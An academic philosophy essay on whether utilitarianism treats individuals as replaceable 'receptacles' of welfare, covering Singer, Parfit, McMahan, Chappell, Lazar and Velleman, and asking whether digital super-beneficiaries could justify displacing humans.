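A thought experiment by Derek Parfit changed Singer's mind about Salt. A pregnant woman learns that her fetus has a defect that will make the child's life considerably worse, though still worth living. She could cure it by taking a harmless pill, but she doesn't bother. Another woman, not yet pregnant, learns that any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same defect. If she waited, her child would not have it, but she doesn't bother either.

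Parfit thought both women act equally wrongly. The pregnant woman's daughter can complain that she would have had a better life if her mother had taken the pill. The other woman's daughter can't make this complaint, because if her mother had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, and she would never have existed. Her life is worth living, so her mother has not made her worse off. This is the Non-Identity Problem. An act can seem wrong because of the lives it leads to, even though it is worse for none of the people who live them.

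Singer's larger example is climate policy, which, as Shulman and Bostrom also noted, affects who is born. If rich countries keep burning the cheapest fuel, the people living on a hotter planet in two centuries will owe their existence to that choice, and we could leave them a document explaining that they therefore have no grounds for complaint. Singer thinks this would not excuse us. To explain why, we have to compare the lives those people will have with the lives other people might have had, which the prior existence view does not allow. But if the welfare of merely possible people matters, he thinks, we are much closer to accepting replaceability.

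### The desire to go on living

In 1979 Singer suggested, as a compromise, applying the prior existence view to self-conscious beings and the total view to the rest. Persson (1995), in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, notes that Singer withdrew this suggestion in the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993). By then he thought that preference utilitarianism alone could separate the two groups. A preference utilitarian tries to satisfy preferences, giving more weight to stronger ones.

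A woman who wants to finish her studies, have children or simply go on living has preferences that her death would thwart. A merely conscious being, one that feels pleasure and pain but has no idea of itself as existing over time, has no such preferences. Singer compares its death with its sleep, which it enters expecting nothing and wakes from with no sense of having existed before. If someone killed it in the night and created another like it, this would be no different from sleeping and waking as far as its own awareness goes. For such a being, Singer says, birth and death cancel each other out. But when someone who wants to go on living dies, the birth of another person does not make up for the loss.

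Lori Gruen, a philosopher who commented on the chapter, replied that few animals live so entirely in the moment. A cow on her way to greener grass wants something she can get only if she is still alive in a few minutes. Singer agreed that animals differ by degrees in how far ahead they look. He thought killing an animal with short-term plans was wrong, but less so than killing one with a clearer and longer view of its future. That seems right, but it leaves him without a sharp boundary between beings that are replaceable and those that are not.

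### Hart's challenge and the debit model

H. L. A. Hart's objection would apply even if the boundary were sharp. In his 1980 review of *Practical Ethics*, he pointed out that preference utilitarians allow other people's preferences to outweigh someone's desire to live. If so, Hart asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?" Suppose someone kills a woman who strongly wants to live, and creates another woman who wants to live just as strongly and gets her wish. If the goal is to have as many satisfied preferences as possible, the replacement seems to involve no loss.

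One of Singer's replies, which Allegri quotes from a 1987 article, was that preference utilitarians want people's preferences to be fulfilled, whether or not this produces any feeling of satisfaction. This is true, but it doesn't answer Hart, since the new woman's preferences are fulfilled too.

Singer's main reply was that creating a preference and then satisfying it differs from satisfying one that already exists. Someone's thirst is a reason to give them water, but not a reason to make people thirsty so that we can give them water. People take a walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner, but Singer thinks they do this because they already want the extra pleasure. He proposed thinking of each unsatisfied preference as a debit in a moral ledger, and of satisfying the preference as only cancelling that debit.

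To illustrate the reply to Hart, suppose the woman's desire to live has a strength of 10. Killing her leaves a debit of 10 that nobody can cancel. Her replacement's equally strong desire to live creates another debit of 10, which the replacement's long life cancels. The first debit remains, however many replacements follow.

The debit model also explains why it would be wrong to conceive the miserable child but not wrong to leave a happy one unconceived. The miserable child's desires are debits that nobody can cancel, whereas satisfying the happy child's desires only cancels the debits they created. On this model, both of Parfit's mothers do wrong because each could have had a child with fewer uncancelled debits.

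But nobody satisfies every desire. A girl who will get 999 of the 1,000 things she ever wants still leaves one unsatisfied desire in the ledger, so on this model her parents should not have had her. Singer admitted that the model seems to imply that it would have been "better if none of us had been born". Allegri associates this conclusion with Schopenhauer and with David Benatar, who defends it in *Better Never to Have Been*. Singer could not accept the conclusion. He imagined a Peopled Universe, whose billions of inhabitants have love, friendship, meaningful work and great art but die with some wishes unfulfilled, and a Nonsentient Universe, in which nobody ever feels anything. He thought the Peopled Universe was obviously better.

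In 2011 Singer added a second kind of value, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Pleasure might have it, and perhaps knowledge and friendship too. He could then say that there is a reason to create happy people, even though creating and satisfying their preferences adds no net value. He admitted that he couldn't say how much of one kind of value makes up for a loss of the other.

Leslie Francis, another commentator on the chapter, asked why a large enough gain elsewhere couldn't outweigh the debit from a killing. Singer conceded that it could. He had meant only that a replacement with an equally good life does not make up for the death, and he had not ruled out killing one being to replace it with another whose life would be much better. A super-beneficiary could be such a replacement.

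### Singer without preferences

By 2014 Singer had given up preference utilitarianism, and in *The Point of View of the Universe* he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended hedonistic utilitarianism. Singer (2025), in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, recalls that his doubts about preferences began around the time his publisher was expecting the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, and he offers this as his excuse for that edition's awkward mixture of values.

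A hedonist cannot appeal to the desire to live to distinguish people from pigs. Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, quotes a passage in which de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that self-awareness has no significance of its own for a hedonist. They think killing humans is generally worse than killing animals because it causes more grief among those close to the victim and more fear among everyone else. Zuolo thinks this commits them to replaceability even more clearly than before, and Delon reads the later Singer in the same way. On this reading, persons are replaceable too, but their rich lives and the many side effects of killing them make them harder to replace without loss. However, Regan designed the secret murder of Aunt Bea to exclude most effects on other people, such as grief and fear. Zuolo argues that neither version of Singer's theory can explain what is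 wrong with a killing that nobody discovers.

In 1975, Singer called it nonsense to say that one can benefit a being by bringing it into existence. In *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), he doubted that it was nonsense. Most people agree that we can harm a child by conceiving it when its life will be short and painful, and it is hard to see why we could not also benefit a child by conceiving it. But he remained unsure whether it is good to create beings who will live happily, and whether doing so could justify killing them.

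### Why the debit model fails

In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, Jeff McMahan (2025) agrees with Singer that some beings are replaceable and that persons are not, but rejects most of Singer's reasons.

McMahan begins with the example of thirst and Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires. A conditional desire matters only if one is going to stay alive. A thirsty man wants water, but he doesn't want to live so that he can drink it. A categorical desire gives a person a reason to go on living, as the wish to see one's children grow up might. The debit model fits many conditional desires but not categorical ones. Quenching an ordinary thirst, for example, only removes a discomfort, though McMahan reports from experience that it can also be an intense pleasure for someone who is really dehydrated.

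People are born with no desires at all and acquire categorical ones only as their minds mature. If acquiring a desire made our lives worse, and satisfying it only made up for the loss, we could never be better off than a newborn who wanted nothing. As far as preferences go, the best possible life would have a value of zero, and nobody's life would be worth living. No one who thinks that getting what we want is part of living well can accept that. So acquiring and satisfying a categorical desire must be a positive good. McMahan argues that if this is good in the life of someone who already exists, it should also count when we create a person who will have such desires and satisfy them. Hart's new preferences would then count again.

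Singer might answer that we welcome a new desire only because it serves an older and more general one, such as the desire to keep having a good life. McMahan replies that, on the debit model, a good life could consist only in satisfying the desires one already has, so there would be no reason to want new ones. He also quotes Bertrand Russell, who thought that people cannot be happy unless they lack some of the things they want, because they need something to strive for.

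The second kind of value does not solve Singer's problem either. McMahan asks whether satisfying preferences always takes priority over this value, however much of it is at stake. If it does, no amount of joy in a child's life could make up for the child's unsatisfied desires, and it is wrong to have children. If it does not, enough joy in new lives can outweigh one person's desire to live, and persons are replaceable. Singer could give absolute priority only to the desire to live. But most people die before they want to, so nearly every new child would still have an unsatisfied desire that nothing could outweigh.

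McMahan concludes more broadly that whether a utilitarian has to treat persons as replaceable depends on whether the theory gives us reasons to create welfare by creating beings who will have it, not on whether welfare consists in pleasure or in satisfied preferences. A hedonist who held the prior existence view would not consider anyone replaceable, while a preference utilitarian who held the total view would have to consider everyone replaceable. Singer's conversion to hedonism therefore changed less than it seemed to. Singer grants in his foreword that McMahan has shown the difficulties of the position Singer held in 2011, but he leaves it to younger philosophers to reply.

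### What the two mothers do not show

McMahan also thinks that Singer misused the Non-Identity Problem. The woman who could wait three months will have one child whatever she does. Parfit called decisions like hers Same Number Choices, because the same number of people exist in every outcome. A farmer who decides whether to replace a hen faces a Different Number Choice, because there will have been one hen if he spares her and two if he kills her and raises another. Parfit recognised that different considerations may apply to such choices.

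McMahan's examples show the difference. Parfit thought that the reason to have a child who will live to 80 instead of a different child who will live only to 60 is as strong as the reason to save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. Each choice adds twenty years of life. Saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 and creating an extra person who will live to 60 each add sixty years, but hardly anyone thinks the reason to create the extra person is as strong, and Parfit never claimed it was. So one can agree with him that both mothers acted equally wrongly without thinking that a new life makes up for the death of a person or even a hen.

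Singer was also relying on a judgment of Parfit's that conflicts with his own theory. If Parfit is right about Same Number Choices, benefiting an existing person is no more important than creating a better-off person instead of a worse-off one, when the difference in welfare is the same. On Singer's 2011 view, benefiting the existing person is more important, because that person wants the benefit.

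### Interests and psychological connection

McMahan still thinks that some beings, including some humans, are replaceable. Many people believe that if a fetus has an incurable condition that would make its life short and of poor quality, the pregnant woman has a moral reason to have an abortion and conceive another child. McMahan argues that anyone who accepts this about a late-term fetus should also accept it about a premature baby who is less developed than that fetus. Singer was publicly vilified for saying much the same, but McMahan gives a different explanation.

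He thinks the strength of a being's present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and on how closely the being is now psychologically connected to its later self. Memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits help connect an adult to her future self. A conscious fetus has almost none of these, and only the continued existence of the same mind connects it to the person it may become. A thought experiment of Williams's suggests that this bare connection matters to some extent. Suppose you know that over the next hour some process will erase all your memories, beliefs and desires while you remain conscious, and that somebody will then torture your body. It would still make sense to fear the torture.

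On McMahan's view, a newborn has an interest in its future, though a very weak one. Killing the newborn would thwart that interest, so we have a reason, for the newborn's own sake, not to kill it. This is the same kind of reason we have not to kill an adult. The newborn is therefore more than a receptacle, even though it may be replaceable.

The reason to create a happy person is different, because no one yet exists who has an interest in being created. For the sake of argument, McMahan follows Singer in calling it an impersonal reason. He thinks it is real but weaker than the reason to give the same benefit to someone who has an interest in it. An adult normally has a good life ahead and a strong connection to it, so her interest in continuing to live will almost always outweigh the impersonal reason to create someone better off. A newborn with a serious congenital condition has only a weak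 interest in a life of lower quality, so the impersonal reason can outweigh that interest if it isn't feasible for both children to live.

### The problem of numbers

This explains why one new life can't make up for killing a person, but what about a hundred, or a million? McMahan raises the problem in words, and it is easy to state as an inequality. Let *w* be the strength of a person's interest in continuing to live, and suppose it counts *k* times as much as an impersonal gain of the same size. If killing that person would make possible *n* new lives, each of value *v*, the new lives outweigh the interest once

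*nv* > *kw*.

Suppose a woman has 50 units of welfare ahead of her, and her connection to her future is strong enough that her present interest in it is only slightly weaker, at 40. If interests count 100 times as much as impersonal gains (*k* = 100), her interest has a weight of 4,000. Fifty new lives worth 80 units each would equal that, and fifty-one would outweigh it. Raising *k* to 10,000 would only increase the number of lives needed to 5,001. An infinite *k* would protect her completely, but then even an existing person's mildest interest, such as an interest in a slightly quieter street, would outweigh the creation of any number of happy lives.

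This is one of McMahan's reasons for rejecting every form of utilitarianism. The prior existence version would avoid the problem by ignoring the new lives, but it gives no reason, apart from effects on others, not to create someone whose whole life would be misery. He therefore turns to constraints, moral bars on treating someone in a certain way even when that would produce more good. One such constraint is against killing people who have not made themselves liable to be killed, as a murderous attacker might. It is stronger for beings of higher moral status, so it protects persons far more than hens or newborns.

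He offers Singer a purely utilitarian alternative, which counts satisfied preferences as positive goods and gives existing preferences priority over impersonal value. In practice, this view would seldom permit replacing a person. But without constraints, it would still permit killing someone who badly wants to live if that made room for enough happy lives, even those of animals such as Singer's mice.

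McMahan does not think that constraints are absolute. He thinks it might be permissible to replace a person in extreme conditions, and that it is perhaps enough if this never happens in practice. That is a safe assumption when the replacements are human, because killing one person hardly ever makes room for fifty-one others. But digital minds could make both *n* and *v* very large. In Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical case, the energy that keeps one human alive supports 120 times as much digital life. The energy for the rest of the woman's life could then support 120 digital lives, each as good as the rest of hers. At 50 units each, those lives total 6,000 units, well over the 4,000 on her side. A single super-beneficiary with more than 4,000 units of welfare ahead of it would also outweigh her interest.

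The replacement could even be a mind that felt intense bliss but had no memory or expectations. All its bliss would count towards *v* if someone proposed to create it. But it would have almost no interest in its own future, so *w* would be tiny if someone proposed to delete it. McMahan's weighting protects beings with strong ties to their own futures, but it does not require their replacements to have such ties.

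Only the constraint then protects the woman, and if a large enough gain can override it, mass-produced digital lives might provide that gain. She would be safer if constraints could be overridden only to prevent disasters, and never just to create more happy lives. But McMahan does not make that distinction, and he allows that replacing a person could in principle be permissible.

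## Can a theory that adds up welfare still value each individual?

McMahan gave up on utilitarianism partly because, under the theory, enough happy newcomers could always outweigh a person's interest in living. Utilitarians can still deny that they treat people as receptacles. They can argue that Regan confused adding up everyone's welfare with caring only about the sum. Richard Yetter Chappell has given the most careful version of this reply, in response to both John Rawls and Regan.

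### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls wrote that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He thought utilitarians take a principle that is sensible for one person and extend it to a whole society. Suppose a student loses 5 units of welfare by studying all summer and later gains 8 from a better job. She ends up 3 units better off. If she instead loses 5 so that a stranger can gain 8, the total still rises by 3, but nobody is 3 units better off, and the student gets nothing in return for her loss.

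Steuwer's *One by one* traces how this objection developed. In 1958, Rawls made what looks like the opposite complaint, that utilitarians see persons as "so many separate directions" in which to send benefits and burdens. He thought they ignored the relations between people and the claims people can make on one another. Steuwer thinks the two complaints fit together, because people are both separate and related, and a principle designed for a single chooser overlooks both facts. Robert Nozick argued that there are only individual people, with no "social entity" that accepts a sacrifice for its own later good, and that a person used for a greater good gets nothing in return. Thomas Nagel thought that moral concern should go to people one at a time, and considered choosing the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person with most reason to object to it.

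Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons*, express the common idea as a requirement that gains and losses have a different moral weight in trade-offs between lives than in trade-offs within one life. This leaves open how different the weight should be. Steuwer recounts the critics' reply that if nobody ever had to lose anything for anyone else's benefit, morality could not demand even a small sacrifice. So those who press the objection have to allow some trade-offs between people and explain what is wrong with the rest. Regan's talk of receptacles is one possible explanation.

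### Pleasures and the people who feel them

Scott Wilson gives the shortest utilitarian answer to Regan, arguing that Regan misunderstood hedonism and intrinsic value. In Wilson's view, a pleasure is a state of the individual who feels it, so anyone who values the pleasure thereby values the individual.

But valuing a state of a person does not always mean valuing the person. Someone can value a neighbour's silence, for example, without caring about the neighbour at all. Whether valuing someone's pleasure amounts to valuing them seems to depend on why one values it.

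Chappell, who cites Wilson, supplies this missing part by separating two theories. On the first, which he calls utility fundamentalism, pleasure is simply good and pain simply bad. If Bob is in agony, a utility fundamentalist sees some agony that she could remove from the world. She will help him, but the benefit to Bob is a side effect of her aim to remove agony. Chappell calls this theory fetishistic and agrees with Regan that it reduces people to places where pleasures and pains occur.

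The second theory is welfarism, on which pleasure is good because it is good for the individual who feels it. A welfarist helps Bob because it benefits him. Chappell imagines that both agents become convinced that some pain is good for Bob in itself, and not just good as a means to something else, the way the sting of a disinfectant is. The welfarist would no longer want to get rid of the pain for its own sake. The utility fundamentalist still would, because she was never aiming at what was good for Bob. The example only requires the agents to believe that the pain is good for Bob in this way, whether or not a pain really could be.

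Most utilitarians could accept welfarism without changing anything else they believe, and it answers much of the complaint that they value experiences rather than individuals. But a welfarist might still be indifferent to who benefits. Even if 20 units of welfare are good because they are good for someone, 20 units for Aunt Bea and 20 units for a stranger could seem interchangeable.

### The two poison victims

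Chappell's main argument starts with a character called Connie the Consequentialist. Two people have swallowed poison, and Connie has enough antidote for one. Both plead with her. She works out that total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, and is completely indifferent, as if choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens.

Connie can't save the wrong person, since neither choice is better than the other. Yet Chappell thinks she is making a deep moral mistake because she treats the two people as fungible. He points out that we usually treat things as fungible when we want them only as means. A thirsty man doesn't mind if someone swaps his glass of water for an identical one, because he only wants to quench his thirst.

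Some things are fungible without being means in the ordinary sense. Chappell is indifferent between a massage for his left foot and an equally pleasant one for his right. He wants pleasure of that kind, and either massage would be an instance of it. He calls the massage a constitutive means because it would be part of what he wants rather than a cause of it. Choosing between saving a great painting and an equally great sculpture is different, because each work is worth saving for itself and the loss of either is a distinct loss.

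The worry is that Connie treats people like the massages when she should treat them more like the artworks. Chappell traces this to her theory of value, which he calls token-monistic utilitarianism. A "token" is a particular thing, as opposed to a type of thing, and on this theory only one particular thing, total welfare, has value for its own sake. Each person's welfare matters only as a part of that total. Chappell accepts that this theory ignores the separateness of persons.

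His alternative is token-pluralistic utilitarianism, on which each person's welfare is a separate final good. Bob's welfare is one such good and Sally's is another, though they are of the same type and count equally. Someone with ideal moral attitudes would therefore have a separate desire for each person's welfare, as strong as the value at stake warrants. If she could save only one of two poison victims, she would be ambivalent, because she would want just as strongly to save each of them. Whichever one she saved, she would have a reason to grieve for the other.

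An agent can be ambivalent about whom to save even when the lives are not hard to compare. Many people feel that if two lives are equally worth saving, an extra dollar for saving one of them should not settle whom to rescue. Utilitarians can allow for this by treating the two lives as only roughly equal in value, but Chappell doesn't think they have to. Even if a tiny extra benefit settled the choice, the agent could still be torn about the person she left to die.

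The same distinction applies when the amounts are unequal. An investor who puts in $5 and gets back $10 has nothing to regret, because both sums are just parts of her wealth. If Bob loses 5 units of welfare so that Sally can gain 10, a token-monist sees only a net gain of 5. A token-pluralist thinks Sally's gain outweighs Bob's loss but does not cancel it, and she regrets the loss for Bob's sake.

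### Separate desires still add up

Token-pluralism changes how a utilitarian should feel about trade-offs, but not which ones she should make. Suppose a power shortage leaves only enough electricity to keep either a hospital patient alive or a digital super-beneficiary running. The patient has 50 units of welfare ahead of her and the digital mind has 5,000. A token-monist gives the electricity to the digital mind and counts a net gain of 4,950. A token-pluralist wants the patient's welfare with a strength of 50 and the digital mind's with a strength of 5,000, so she does the same, though she will mourn the patient and may apologise to her before she dies.

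Valuing individuals separately also does not weaken the case for favouring a large population of ordinary digital minds. In a later essay, *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues that it strengthens the case for adding up welfare. If I want fudge and chocolate but lose interest in one as soon as I get the other, I probably only wanted something sweet. If I want each for its own sake, getting both is better than getting one. In the same way, someone who wants each of five people to live has five desires that a rescue can satisfy, and will be more upset if all five die than if one does.

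Chappell contrasts two imaginary agents. Aggregating Amy wants each person to flourish. Generic Jim wants only the worst-off person, whoever that is, to be as well off as possible, and he stops caring about a person's suffering once he finds someone suffering more. Chappell thinks Amy plainly values people as separate individuals and Jim doesn't. He concludes that only those who add up welfare fully respect the separateness of persons.

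He is right about Jim, but few people who oppose adding up welfare are like Jim. Someone could want each person to flourish just as Amy does, and be five times as upset about five deaths as about one, yet still refuse to kill one person to save five because she thinks there are limits on what she may do to get what she wants. Amy's desires determine which outcomes she hopes for, but the utilitarian verdict also requires the principle that people ought always to bring about the outcome they have most reason to hope for.

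Chappell (2015), in *Wronging for Utilitarians*, argues that utilitarians can say an agent has wronged a particular victim, and not merely produced less welfare than possible. If each person's welfare is a separate good, an agent can give too little weight to someone's interests and harm her without justification. This works well for ordinary murders, but it leaves a similar gap in Regan's story, where killing Aunt Bea really does produce the most welfare. If her doctor gave her interests their full weight and found that the children's interests outweighed them, then on this account he did not wrong her. He ought only to feel bad on her behalf about killing her, which would hardly satisfy Regan.

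### Lazar's objections

The philosopher Seth Lazar pressed this point in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*. His main aim there is to explain why people may sometimes do less than the best, for instance by spending an evening on their own interests when they could be helping others, but he also makes two objections to Chappell.

The first is that nobody could hold the token-monistic view that Chappell rejects. Total welfare is just everyone's welfare taken together, so if the total is valuable for its own sake, each person's welfare must be too. Treating people's welfare as completely fungible would then be a conceptual mistake, and it would be unfair to read critics as accusing utilitarians of it.

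Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, replied that Lazar had overlooked constitutive means. We can care about a whole and care about its parts only because they belong to it, as most of us do with money or foot massages. Someone with this attitude does not mind if one part replaces another, as long as the whole is no smaller. Whether people's welfare is like this is then a real moral question, and Chappell answers that it isn't. His position is stronger than Lazar's, because Connie's indifference, though chilling, is coherent.

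Lazar's second objection is harder to answer. He thinks the separateness of persons concerns what we ought to do and has nothing to do with attitudes. He imagines a nature reserve manager who has to cull some kangaroos because the population is starving. It would be callous to feel nothing about the deaths, and the good of the herd does not cancel them out. But Lazar thinks the cull is justified, because kangaroos lack the moral status of humans and we may treat them as mere sites for realising value. So regret can be fitting even when we are permitted to ignore the separateness of individuals.

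He adds that the same is true within a single life. When he got up at all hours to house-train his Labrador, the later benefit justified the lost sleep but did not cancel it. If losses within one life can be non-fungible too, fungibility can't be the difference between trade-offs between people and trade-offs within a life.

Chappell (2018), in *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons*, answers that if each kangaroo's death calls for regret, we are recognising that each kangaroo matters, rather than treating them as mere sites of value. On trade-offs within a life, he partly agrees. Someone who becomes a human rights lawyer instead of an artist may reasonably regret the art she never made. But Chappell thinks that if he had a headache today, expected a similar one tomorrow and had only one painkiller, he should be indifferent about when to take it. Many trade-offs within a life are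 like this one, which would explain why critics use them as a contrast.

He also challenges his opponents to start from what it is to value separate persons properly, and then show that this requires constraints on harming people. If "the separateness of persons" just means that there are such constraints, then utilitarians trivially deny it, and the phrase adds nothing to the argument.

I think the kangaroo case supports each of them on a different point. Chappell is right that a manager who mourns each animal does not see them as empty containers. But she still shoots them. If someone proposed culling humans because there were too many for the food supply, his intention to mourn each one would be little comfort. People who object to utilitarianism because it neglects the separateness of persons usually want individuals protected from being killed in this way, whereas token-pluralism implies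 only that each death should be regretted.

Lazar tries to meet the challenge by distinguishing the value of people's welfare from the value of people. Suppose an agent cares about the welfare of two men, Gareth and Geraint, for its own sake. If she would impose a loss of any size X on Geraint whenever it gave Gareth X + 1, then only the amounts of welfare determine what she ought to do, and Geraint himself makes no difference. Lazar thinks that Geraint matters unconditionally, meaning that his importance never depends only on how much welfare he stands to gain or lose. Geraint must therefore have some protection beyond the value of his welfare, and a benefit to Gareth can justify harming Geraint only if it outweighs both the harm and that protection.

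Lazar admits that this presupposes his own account of moral status, which a utilitarian would reject, and he doubts that the dispute can start from shared premises. The protection he defends rules out harming one person for a marginally larger benefit to another, but he thinks killing one person to save enough others can be permissible. So a large enough gain to super-beneficiaries could outweigh this protection, just as it could outweigh the extra importance that McMahan gives to a person's interests.

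### Does the person come first?

Another way to resist adding up welfare is to deny that it is valuable in its own right. In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, an essay on assisted suicide, Velleman (1999) recalls a dinner during his chemotherapy at which a fellow philosopher, who did not know he was ill, defended smoking on the grounds that its pleasures could make up for an early death. Velleman felt insulted, and he later concluded that this was because the smoker had treated benefits and harms as the only values at stake in his own death.

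Velleman argues that what is good for a person matters only because the person has value, which he, following Kant, calls dignity. People who come to hate themselves often stop caring whether life treats them well, and they would be right to if they really were worthless. Velleman compares the way welfare depends on the person for its value to the way a means depends on its end. If a medicine matters only because the patient does, it makes no sense to ask whether the medicine might be worth more than the patient. He thinks it makes just as little sense to weigh a person's pleasures against the person.

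Velleman took this analysis of welfare from Stephen Darwall. In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) holds that for something to be good for a person is for it to be rational to want it for that person's sake, insofar as one cares about them. A depressed man might agree that going out with friends would be good for him but not see why that matters. Darwall thinks the man is mistaken, because the man is worth caring about, but is not contradicting himself. This reverses Regan's analogy, since the drink (welfare) is now worth having only because of the cup (the person).

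Even if this order of explanation is right, I don't think it stops us from adding up the welfare of different people. Velleman's comparison rules out weighing the smoker's pleasures against the smoker, because their value depends on his. But the value of Gareth's welfare depends on Gareth's value, not Geraint's. The medicine for five patients can't be worth more than those five patients, but that leaves open whether saving them could justify letting a sixth die. Ruling that out requires the separate claim that persons themselves are not to be weighed against each other.

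Darwall's account leaves even more room for adding up welfare. Someone who cares about Gareth sees Gareth's being better off as good without qualification, which gives everyone a reason to promote it. If all people are equally worth caring about, a natural next step is to give equal gains equal weight and do as much good as possible. Darwall notes that utilitarianism began this way. Francis Hutcheson, who first wrote in English of the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers, based the principle on universal benevolence.

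A token-pluralist can and should therefore accept that persons come first. Darwall points out that one could want someone's welfare for its own sake, as a miser wants money, without caring about the person. Chappell's ideal agent avoids this only if she wants Bob's welfare for Bob's sake. Chappell seems to have this in mind already, since he says that harms are regrettable for the sake of the people who suffer them. If so, Lazar is unfair to say that such an agent values the welfare and not Gareth. She values Gareth, though she would still sacrifice Geraint for him if the gain were larger.

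Respect, which Darwall distinguishes from care, might stop her. When a toddler refuses broccoli, a caring parent asks only what is good for the child. Once the child has grown up, his choices carry weight even when they are bad for him. Respect is a response to a person's dignity, which Darwall understands as a set of constraints on how others may treat that person. The barrier to sacrificing one person for another would then come from these constraints, not from the claim that welfare matters for the sake of persons.

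Theunissen explains the value of persons in the opposite direction, holding that human beings are valuable because they can be good for themselves by leading flourishing lives. This makes the value of persons less mysterious than Velleman's dignity. But Russow's worry about inherent value applies here too, since a super-beneficiary can do itself far more good than a human can and so might count as more valuable.

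### People who do not exist yet

Token-pluralism is weakest when the people concerned may never exist. Chappell approaches this problem through the example of Harry, a real man the agent has never heard of. The agent can't have a desire about Harry in particular, so she has to rely on a general desire for the welfare of people she doesn't know. Chappell thinks this is harmless because the general desire stands in for the separate desires she would have if she knew more, and reflects her belief that each of those strangers matters.

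When people are merely possible, the placeholder has nobody to stand for. Chappell concedes that we can't want a happy child to exist for that child's own sake if the child never exists. Our desire must be in some sense impersonal, perhaps for the sake of the world. He still thinks we can keep such desires separate. We can want Bill to have a happy child and also want Max to have one, and regret that Max has none even if Bill's child will have the better life.

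A critic could say that the only difference here is between Bill and Max, who do exist. Indifference seems fine about whether the hundredth child born in 2500 will be a boy or a girl. Chappell isn't sure, and suggests that we may be failing to imagine vividly how much each person's identity matters. But if distant possible people are fungible, he says, every moral theory will have to accommodate that.

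That last reply is too generous to utilitarians. Other theories may also have to treat possible people as interchangeable, but many of them imply that the welfare of possible people gives us little or no reason to harm anyone who already exists. On the total view, it can give us a decisive reason. Chappell leaves open whether we should prefer benefiting actual people to creating happier ones, and says that utilitarians who find this preference plausible could build it into their theory of value. Without that preference, a token-pluralist might let an existing woman die so that a digital mind could come into being. The token-pluralist could regret the death for the woman's sake, but before the digital mind existed, could not want the new life for that mind's sake.

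## Does displacing humans with digital minds treat either as a receptacle?

Digital minds could displace humans in several ways. A government might move resources from humans to super-beneficiaries that already exist. Someone might kill humans and create happier minds in their place. Humanity might also die out peacefully, because people choose artificial successors instead of children. Digital minds could also displace one another, as when a company deletes one mind to run a newer model on the same hardware.

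Regan's talk of receptacles combined complaints about three claims: that only experiences have value (the value complaint), that one individual can replace another without loss (the replacement complaint), and that one may make an individual lose so that others gain (the sacrifice complaint). These complaints don't all apply to every kind of displacement, and sometimes the digital minds have better grounds for complaint than the humans.

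### Moving resources to existing super-beneficiaries

Suppose AI has taken most jobs and the state pays everyone a basic income. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds multiply quickly, equal payments would shrink towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which may be far less than a human needs. If the state instead rationed the money by how much good it does, it would buy a digital mind another year of life before it bought a human another day. Competition from digital workers could also push wages below what a human can live on. Humans could then die out even if no one attacked them.

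The sacrifice complaint applies here because the humans lose so that others can gain. But losing out to others does not by itself make someone a receptacle. If 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital persons shared everything equally, humans together would receive about 0.1%, even though each human would count for exactly as much as each digital person.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, show that different kinds of familiar principles could marginalize humans. One principle is that we owe beings concern in proportion to their capacity for pleasure and pain. If an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity, the world's roughly 10<sup>19</sup> insects have as much as ten trillion humans. Another principle gives at least equal rights to any being that can consciously deliberate as well as a human, and there might be very many future AI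 systems with such rights. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong take no position on whether to accept the radical conclusions or reject the principles. The principle about rights does not treat anyone as a receptacle for welfare, so humans could lose a great deal under it without being able to object, as Regan does, that they are being treated as receptacles.

Humans have a stronger complaint against someone who maximises total welfare, because she would not stop at equal shares.

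A super-beneficiary can be displaced too. Suppose a digital mind called Ada gets 1,000 units of welfare from resources that would give a human 1, and therefore receives nearly everything. Engineers then build Boris, who gets 2,000 units from the same resources. Ada now loses nearly everything to Boris for the same reason that humans lost it to her, so whoever is less efficient at the time, human or digital, can complain of being sacrificed.

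Ada, Boris and the humans can all make the value complaint against Chappell's utility fundamentalist, who simply wants pleasure to exist. A token-pluralist avoids that complaint but would still move the resources.

An individual-affecting view does not protect the humans, because everyone involved already exists. Prioritarianism, which gives a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is, protects them somewhat. Ada already has so much that another unit for her counts for little, so a prioritarian might leave the humans a small share. This protection fails once people can create new minds.

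### Killing humans and creating happier minds

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, considers the principle of Beneficent Replacement, which holds that replacing one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries ("supers") always makes a population better. Each super has 100 times the human's welfare, and the ten together use no more resources than the human did. Hong rejects the principle but thinks nearly every standard view of welfare implies it.

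Suppose 100 humans each have a welfare of 1. The average view divides total welfare by the number of individuals, and a typical prioritarian view adds the square roots of their welfare levels.

| View | 100 humans | 99 humans and 10 supers | 1,000 supers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 1,099 | 100,000 |
| Average | 1 | about 10.1 | 100 |
| Prioritarian (square root) | 100 | 199 | 10,000 |

The square root reduces the supers' advantage without removing it. A human with a welfare of 1 contributes 1 to the prioritarian sum, and a super with a welfare of 100 contributes 10, so ten supers contribute 100. Even if welfare above the best human level added nothing to the sum, ten supers would still outweigh one human. Each replacement improves the world on all three views, so the best world is one with no humans left.

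A strict individual-affecting view avoids this conclusion because the replacement benefits nobody who would otherwise have existed. But Hong argues that the view cannot rank the two worlds as equally good either. Suppose a world with one of the new minds, Super Siri, were exactly as good as a world without her. Making her 100 times happier would then make her world the better one, even though nobody would be better off than if she had never existed. On the strict view, the two worlds are therefore incomparable, so there is no reason to replace humanity or to prefer a future with humans in it.

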